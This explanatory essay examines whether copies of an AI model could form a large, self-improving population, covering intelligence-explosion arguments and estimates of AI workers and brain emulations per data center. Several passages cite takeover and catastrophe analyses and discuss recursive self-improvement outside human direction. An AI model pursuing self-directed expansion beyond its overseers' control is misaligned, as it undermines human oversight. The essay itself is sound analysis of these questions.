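# Could a self-improving AI grow to the equivalent of a small civilization of minds, and what could stop it?

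## What exactly is being claimed?

An AI model is software, so a company that has trained one can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Some researchers and company heads conclude that a capable enough model would, almost as soon as it existed, amount to a workforce as large as the population of a town or even a country. Many of them also expect this workforce to do AI research and build better models, and so become larger and more capable without much help from people.

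There are two claims here, and discussions of AI often run them together. The size claim is that one trained model can run as a population comparable to that of a town, city or country, on whatever chips and software exist at the time. The growth claim is that this population can improve and enlarge itself. Either could be true without the other. A million AI clerks who never got better at their work, for example, would satisfy only the size claim. The idea of growth began with a single machine that kept redesigning itself, which would satisfy only part of the growth claim. The evidence for the two claims also differs. Anyone with figures for chips and models can roughly estimate the population, but growth depends on how research effort turns into discoveries, which nobody understands very well.

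### Training once, running many times

The systems in question are mostly language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model text, compare its guesses about what comes next with what actually does, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve its guesses. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks correctly. Running the trained model is called inference.

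Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, and thousands can run at once with the same parameters. An agent is an instance that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Each token an instance writes depends on the tokens before it, so it is far easier to use extra chips to run more instances at once than to make a single instance faster. The speed of a single instance is called its serial speed.

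A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and engineers rate chips by how many FLOP they perform per second. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per parameter to produce a token and about six per parameter to learn from one. The computation used to train a model on a given amount of text would therefore let the finished model write roughly three times as much. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, more than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. When training ends, the same machines can run a great many instances of the model at once.

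People noticed this asymmetry long before language models existed. Solomonoff (1985) observed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that training a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next one would cost very little, because the contents of memory can be transferred quickly between machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in an essay for the online magazine Edge, writing that a copied intellect can "start life fully-fledged" with everything its predecessors knew. Each new person, by contrast, needs about two decades of care and schooling.

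Running the copies still costs money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, lists computation, memory, energy, communication and maintenance among the things they would continue to need. It also cautions that a copy may lack the judgment and experience of the expert it appears to duplicate, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do.

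### Machines that design machines

The growth claim came first, sketched in a 1962 essay of three or four pages, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and working up, at many times the expense, to one with the latent intelligence of a baby. People could then school that machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that would be bigger and much cheaper for its size.

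Good's better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including a proviso that later quotations often drop, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's timing was badly off (in 1962 he guessed 1978), but his argument does not depend on the date.

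Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished this intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes within four years. Neither explosion requires the other, since machines might get faster without getting smarter. In a footnote, Chalmers added a "population explosion", a rapidly growing number of artificial AI researchers, and credited Solomonoff with discussing it.

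Good's reasoning has a gap because it doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, and every later percentage gain is half the one before. Each machine would still improve on its maker, but the total improvement would never pass about 21 percent. An explosion requires gains that hold steady, grow, or at least come faster and faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the idea since the 1990s, took up this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recasting Good's paragraph as a question about the returns a mind gets when it reinvests its own cognitive gains. In the closing section, he calls the subject an open problem.

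### From one machine to a population

Solomonoff had put the two claims together decades earlier. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for advancing computer science. He thought that once someone had built a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability, making ten thousand copies should take not much more than ten years, and that the copies would match the whole profession. In 1985 he guessed that the hardware for one such machine would cost $10 million, so ten thousand would cost $100 billion. With prices halving about every four years, the total would fall to $100 million after forty years.

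Then he let the duplicates do research. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the starting community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the community grows at the rate *Rx*, and that the percentage growth of *x* is proportional to *c*, so that twice the researchers bring twice the pace of improvement. Together the assumptions give

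dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where *A* is about 0.173, the value at which a community of constant size doubles *x* every four years. Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. That takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, which means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to add a second community. It takes 11.1 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the explosion less than fivefold.

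Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down. He suspected the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because every past fall in price had needed a radically new technology. He instead estimated at least hundredfold growth in 11 years. His model also leaves out any tendency for discoveries to become harder as a field matures, and much of the present argument depends on that omission.

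The size claim no longer depends on a forecast of hardware prices, because companies already run large numbers of model instances at once. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that, in a sense, a "whole (small) civilization's worth of AI minds" exists as soon as a company releases a new model and starts enough instances to meet demand. This appears in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* They estimate in a footnote that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, were running at any moment in August 2025, which is roughly the population of Samoa. The footnote does not show how they arrived at the figure.

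The comparison comes with heavy caveats. The fleets do not all work in harmony, and the footnote puts little weight on the analogy because its authors doubt that an AI instance will ever be very similar to an individual human. They want only to establish that large numbers are easy to reach if numbers turn out to matter, and their best guess is that numbers won't. This is a much more modest claim than the word "civilization" suggests. The If Anyone Builds It supplement is bolder about timing, saying that population growth that takes humans hundreds of years can take AI minutes. That holds only until the spare computers run out. Then somebody has to build more, which happens "at the speed of industry".

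Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described a grander possibility. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. He wrote that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software might slow them down. The instances could work separately or collaborate as people do. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

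Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, to convey what such a country would mean for national security. The number is an illustration, but Fortune soon treated it as an estimate in the headline of a news report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, which credited every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners. A million instances at fifty times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people if speed and numbers were interchangeable, but Amodei offers no such calculation.

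Other estimates vary widely. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* reports that the forecast *AI 2027* has one system doing the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. These estimates assume different models and hardware, and they count different things. The GPT-5 figure counts sessions of an existing product, regardless of what they were doing, while Karnofsky's counts copies of a hypothetical system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. A more useful unit is the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of AI running time needed to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do.

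The fullest recent statement of both claims is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The size claim is that if AI systems become as good as experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

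The claim is that those researchers would expand their own workforce by improving AI. One way is to raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given level of ability requires. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Better research also yields more capable models, which join the work at once. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. If better software alone makes progress accelerate, with the stock of chips held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that with AI research fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

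Some critics doubt that the self-improvement loop would keep working. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, since today's agents are many instances of the same training. He argues that improvement that feeds on itself needs diverse inputs, and that without them the loop behaves like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. This objection doesn't rule out a hundred thousand AI workers, but if they are nearly identical, they may have fewer different ideas than their number suggests.

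### Faster, more numerous, better

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways of exceeding human thought. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, explains quality superintelligence by comparison with the gap between humans and other animals.

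A head count measures only the collective form, and only part of it, because better organization also improves a collective. Speed and numbers are poor substitutes for each other on many tasks. The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Adding workers helps most when a job splits into parts that they can do at the same time.

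Even the number of minds becomes unclear when machines are closely linked. Good wrote in 1962 that with tight enough communication, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Solomonoff expected such a merged machine to outperform the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because its parts could access one another quickly and in full detail, whereas scientists have to rely on talking.

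"Civilization" can also refer to a level of ability rather than a number of minds. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to Bostrom's next chapter, describes a curve on which machine intelligence passes human level and then a "crossover", where the AI itself supplies most of the inputs to its further growth. A single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization only after this crossover, when self-improvement is already under way. The small civilization in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement is instead a number of running instances, which a company can reach without any self-improvement.

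### What might stop it

Several things could cap the population or keep it from growing:

- Processing power: chips perform only so many FLOP per second, which limits how much work all the instances together can do.
- Memory: each instance's working notes take up room in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips.
- Experiments: researchers of any kind have to test ideas on computers, and a larger workforce may have to share the same machines.
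- Ideas getting harder to find: Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers.
- Data: the supply of internet text may grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028.
- Time: a large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for it.
- Work that resists automation: a few tasks that still need people could set the pace for everything else.
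- Physical limits: Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

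## How many human-equivalent minds could existing computers run?

Processing power is the first limit on the number of AI workers, and researchers usually estimate that limit by counting tokens. They estimate how many tokens a company's computers can produce in a day, then divide by the number needed to do one person's daily work. If the computers can produce a trillion tokens a day and a day's work takes a million, the company has the equivalent of a million workers.

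Companies seldom publish the first number, but outsiders can estimate it from news reports, prices and usage figures. The second is much harder to estimate, because a model and a person do the same job in different ways.

### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made such an estimate for OpenAI in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* News reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that about 44 percent of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, was used to run models, and the rest to train new ones or run experiments.

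At their rated speed, that many chips could perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. Chips running language models are much slower than that, and Epoch AI assumed they would reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, which leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOP per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

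A second estimate of the same number comes from usage figures. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI projected 4 billion by September. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software added another 25%, GPT-5 was generating 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

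This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 4,000 tokens per message. At 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, and perhaps 50 tokens a second per instance, more than 4 million instances would have to be running at once. Yudkowsky and Soares put the number at only 200,000. The two estimates would roughly agree if a ChatGPT message took about 200 tokens, the length of a short reply with no reasoning beforehand. The calculation from chips doesn't depend on message length, so OpenAI could have had the capacity for millions of instances even if it was running far fewer.

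Epoch AI first used thinking speed to estimate how many tokens a human workday is worth. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. That figure would be right only if a GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason to expect this.

Another way to estimate the number is to count the tokens an AI uses on tasks that people also do. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, has run them on software tasks that it also timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

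By this measure, GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time. Other tasks, such as translating a document, can take GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about them. Epoch AI therefore blended the two conversions, in a calculation it calls speculative, and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

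Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at leading AI companies, though it is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Most jobs also include tasks that it could not do with any number of tokens, so the estimate doesn't imply that OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees.

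OpenAI's customers were already using those 19 trillion tokens a day, so putting all seven million to work on something else would have meant switching off ChatGPT. But OpenAI could have more than doubled that number by halting its training and experiments and using the chips they ran on.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues used the same method to arrive at their millions of researchers. In their supplementary materials, they give OpenAI a round 10¹³ tokens a day. For a researcher's day, they turn to a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Then

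10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate, but both estimates apply the same method to the same company, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Only the research tasks are new. The range also accounts only for error in the tokens per researcher-day and treats the 10¹³ as fixed.

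A bigger worry is that nobody has yet measured how much computation an expert-level AI researcher would need. The figure of 20 million depends on its needing no more than today's systems. If it needed ten times as much computation per token and ten times as many tokens for a day's research, existing computers could run only 200,000 researchers.

Such a high cost might not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If prices kept falling at anything like that rate, most of a hundredfold penalty would be gone within two years. But developers tend to spend their savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the best available model may not get cheaper. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of population estimates from late 2024, points out that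 if developers reach human-level performance by letting models think for longer, they may get there sooner but with fewer AI workers, because each worker uses more of the available computation.

### The chips that trained the model

The idea that an AI company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model is older than these estimates. It comes from comparing the resources needed to train a model with those needed to run it, as Amodei does.

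Suppose a model has *N* parameters and learns from *D* tokens of text over *T* seconds. By the usual rules of thumb, the chips must perform 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second during training, and running the model takes 2*N* FLOP per token. Once training ends, the same chips can therefore write

(6*ND*/*T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.

The number of human-equivalent minds that a model's training chips could run depends on how much text the model learned from and how quickly, not on the model's size. A larger model takes more computation to run, but training it on the same text in the same time takes proportionally more chips. The chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could then generate about 5 million tokens per second. If 10 tokens per second is equivalent to one person, that is about half a million people.

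The best-known estimate is for GPT-4. According to *Counting AGIs*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips performing 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He also assumed that generating a token takes 10¹² FLOP, so those chips could generate 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second for each copy, OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Davidson expected the number to grow about tenfold with each generation, to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

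In a more ambitious calculation from the same period, a quarter of the world's AI chips spend a year training one model. The same chips could then run on the order of 500,000 streams of that model at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 8 tokens per second, so each stream would count as about six people by thinking speed.

These early estimates lacked facts that later ones could use. For example, OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. *Counting AGIs* repeated the exercise with a widely believed figure of 1.76 trillion parameters and several measures of human speed, from typing (about 1.2 tokens per second) to Davidson's generous total for thinking, speaking and writing (10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second). If GPT-4 used all its parameters for every token, the training chips could run between 52,000 and 595,000 human equivalents.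 If it used only a tenth of them, as some models do, the range was 518,000 to 5.9 million. The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, although all of them assume the same hardware.

The formula also overstates how efficiently chips run models. During training, a chip can process a long stretch of text at once, whereas an instance has to write its tokens one after another, which makes it harder to keep the chip busy. But an estimate based on training chips leaves out any chips that a company keeps for serving customers, which made up nearly half of OpenAI's total by 2025.

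More fundamentally, these calculations measure a person by how fast they produce words. That made some sense when chatbots answered straight away. But newer models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so their writing speed is a poor guide to how much work they finish. METR's measurements allowed later estimates to use the number of tokens a job takes, which is a better basis for counting workers.

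### Counting hours

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study that bases its estimate on high-bandwidth memory, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The study uses projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, could be made, then multiplies by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. It estimates 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models.

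An agent in this study is one session that runs nonstop, 168 hours a week. A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, so each agent works the hours of about 4.2 employees. Together, the agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Estimates based on more efficient models are much larger. Using measurements for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, Li and Bye get 1.9 billion agents, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats this as an upper bound. The gap between the two results comes from how many agents fit on a chip, which depends mainly on memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran 1.4.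 If Li and Bye used a similar figure for DeepSeek, they must be expecting as much memory as around 33 million GB300s have, and their range for the most capable models is then only one to five agents per chip.

Many of these chips don't exist yet, and delays in building data centers could leave some of them idle once they do. The comparison also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, regardless of how much each gets done. Token counts provide a rough check on this assumption. An agent writing 35 tokens per second, about the slowest that users will tolerate, produces 21 million tokens in a week without breaks. At METR's rates, a person's five-day work week takes 4 to 40 million tokens. By this measure, one agent would do the work of half a person to five people, so 4.2 is toward the optimistic end.

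Agents also need a steady supply of work to run all week, and customers to pay for it. Most AI products today spend much of their time waiting for a person to type the next command, according to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. So the world may build enough computing power to run more agents than it has uses for.

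### Tokens served in 2026

A few months earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecast a shortage. It found that the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The two forecasts conflict, but the May analysis contains much newer counts than the ones behind the seven million figure.

The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google alone reported 1.2 billion a second. The worldwide figure comes to around 430 trillion tokens a day, more than twenty times the estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Much of this is probably text that models read, which takes less chip time per token than writing. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, as in a typical request, they write about 48 trillion a day.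 At METR's rates, this would be enough for 6 to 60 million workers, although a good part of it is used for things like summarizing search results.

Google's traffic has kept growing since. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40 percent more than three months before. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day through one company's API.

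The May analysis also calculates how many tokens the chips could write if they were fully used. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5 was at its release, and corrects the theoretical speeds using benchmark runs on real chips. The result depends heavily on how much text the model has in its context as it writes. The last column of the table divides each day's output by 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day.

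| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Tokens written per day | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary request) | 20 billion | 1,700 trillion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 43 trillion | 5 to 54 million |

The figure in the first row is forty times the figure in the last, although the chips and the model are the same in every row. The lower rows are more relevant to an AI workforce, because an agent that spends a day on one project builds up a long record of what it has read and tried.

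The 2025 estimate fits the middle row reasonably well. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If OpenAI's 480,000 could support 7 million workers, all the chips together could support about 220 million. This comparison is crude because older chips are much worse at running agents.

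These numbers go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents can grow even faster because newer chips are better suited to running them. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If OpenAI has kept pace with the rest of the world and a day's work still takes as many tokens, its seven million workers of 2025 would now be between 20 and 30 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 percent of its computing power.

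### What a day's work costs

Token use at software companies gives a little outside evidence of how many tokens a day's work takes, which more data on chips won't settle. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 million tokens of output at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around 1 million tokens of output per person per day. Both figures fall between METR's 0.8 and 8 million. But those tokens help an engineer who still chooses the tasks and checks the results, and doing the work without the engineer might take many more.

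Nobody knows how many more tokens than a person a model would need to do the same work. *Counting AGIs* considers ratios of up to 10,000 to 1. At that extreme, and with human thinking speed as the baseline, an AI doing one person's work would use 2.4 billion tokens a day. OpenAI's whole capacity in 2025 would then have been equivalent to about 8,000 people. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, each would have cost $24,000 a day, so hardly anyone would have paid for them. GPT-5 was much cheaper for work it could do well. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $1 to $10 with the model, compared with $50 to $100 with an engineer.

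A population of hundreds of thousands is therefore a cautious estimate for a single leading company, at least on tasks that models can already do. It is at the bottom of the 2025 interval for OpenAI and well below the 2 million at the low end of Chan and colleagues' range. The only figures near or below it are the early calculations from training chips and a count by brain computation, which gives OpenAI about 100,000 workers. For all the world's chips, even the least favorable row of the table gives 5 million. The estimate could still be too high for top-level research, where a day's work by an expert-level model might take a hundred times as much computation as Chan and colleagues assume.

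## How many simulated human brains could a data center hold?

The counts so far measure how much work AI can do. A language model can do an accountant's job without reproducing what happens in an accountant's brain, so a company that runs a million instances hasn't literally simulated a million people. To do that, it would have to run models of human brains.

The figure of about 100,000 brains for OpenAI's computers is based on the computing power needed to do everything a brain can do, by whatever method works. This is often confused with the computing power needed to copy a brain so closely that the copy works in the same way. If each brain had to be copied that closely, the same computers might hold only a dozen, or none.

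Researchers call the close copy a whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, say it has to match the brain's internal causes as well as the outward results, while a simulation only has to match the results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

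### Estimating the brain's computing power

The usual figure for a brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computing power would be enough to match the brain on cognitive tasks.

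The method he relies on most estimates the cost of modeling the brain's own mechanisms. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Suppose that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and that the average neuron fires once a second. Then

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

If computing the effect of each spike at a synapse takes one FLOP, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. None of these inputs is certain. With a tenth as many synapses and a tenth of the firing rate, the total falls to 10¹³. With the original synapse count and firing rate but 100 FLOP per spike, it rises to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith finds estimates anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

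Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computing power that job needs to the size of the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with programs for basic image processing and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex, the other common choice, does.

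The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and under Landauer's principle, a physical law, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP's worth of work in the brain erases at least one bit, a computer shouldn't need more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second to match it. Carlsmith doubts that the true requirement is above this kind of limit, though he doesn't think the argument is conclusive.

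The last method, which Carlsmith mentions only briefly, estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how much neurons signal to each other and assumed that brains do as much arithmetic per signal as computers do. That gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the assumption holds.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. These are personal judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some experts start from simple neuron models that have had some success and want evidence before adding anything, while others start from the full biological complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. Experiments don't easily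 settle this. When two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely, the methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith's figure also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create.

### A hundred thousand brains

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's computers could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day when running models, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If simulating one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 120,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

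Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Part of that gap comes from working hours, because the 7 million are people who work eight hours a day, while the 120,000 brains would run around the clock. If the brains never needed to rest, they would do the work of about 350,000 people, a twentieth of 7 million.

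The two methods conflict less than they seem to. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP among 7 million workers gives each about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second over an eight-hour day, within Carlsmith's range.

But that range is very wide. The same computers could match 12 million brains if each brain needed 10¹³ FLOP per second, but only 1,200 if each needed 10¹⁷. If a brain needed 10²¹, OpenAI would have needed eight or nine times as many chips to match one brain.

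OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites, but Colossus, a single data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built, started with 100,000 H100 chips. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at full speed one chip would match one brain. Running at 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, the range Epoch AI gives, those chips could have matched 5,000 to 30,000 brains.

### What a faithful copy would need

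An emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom explain the problem in terms of scale separation, which means that a system can be modeled at one scale without tracking the finer detail below it. Software can emulate a computer chip by tracking its logic operations and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because small variations in current don't change the logic. Turbulent water lacks this separation because the smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains also lack it at every scale, emulation is infeasible. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is some reason to worry that fine detail matters.

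Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of the mind (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11), and estimate what simulating a human brain would require at most of them. The last column of the table divides OpenAI's 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second by the processing needed.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Memory (terabytes) | Brains on OpenAI's 2025 computers |
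|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 120,000 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 120 |
| 5 | Electrical activity in thousands of compartments per neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Also the chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 0.00001 |

At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the experts thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might have to track proteins, at level 8 or 9, which would require 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second. Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing by ten thousand, so the number of brains a data center could hold depends far more on the level than on the number of chips.

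The level 4 figure also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per connection and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, gives a newer estimate that matches the higher figure: about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for a human-scale model, with 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could run about a dozen brains. The true number may be lower, because Epoch AI's total is for the low-precision arithmetic that suits language models, and Zanichelli and colleagues assume more precise arithmetic, which chips do two to four times more slowly.

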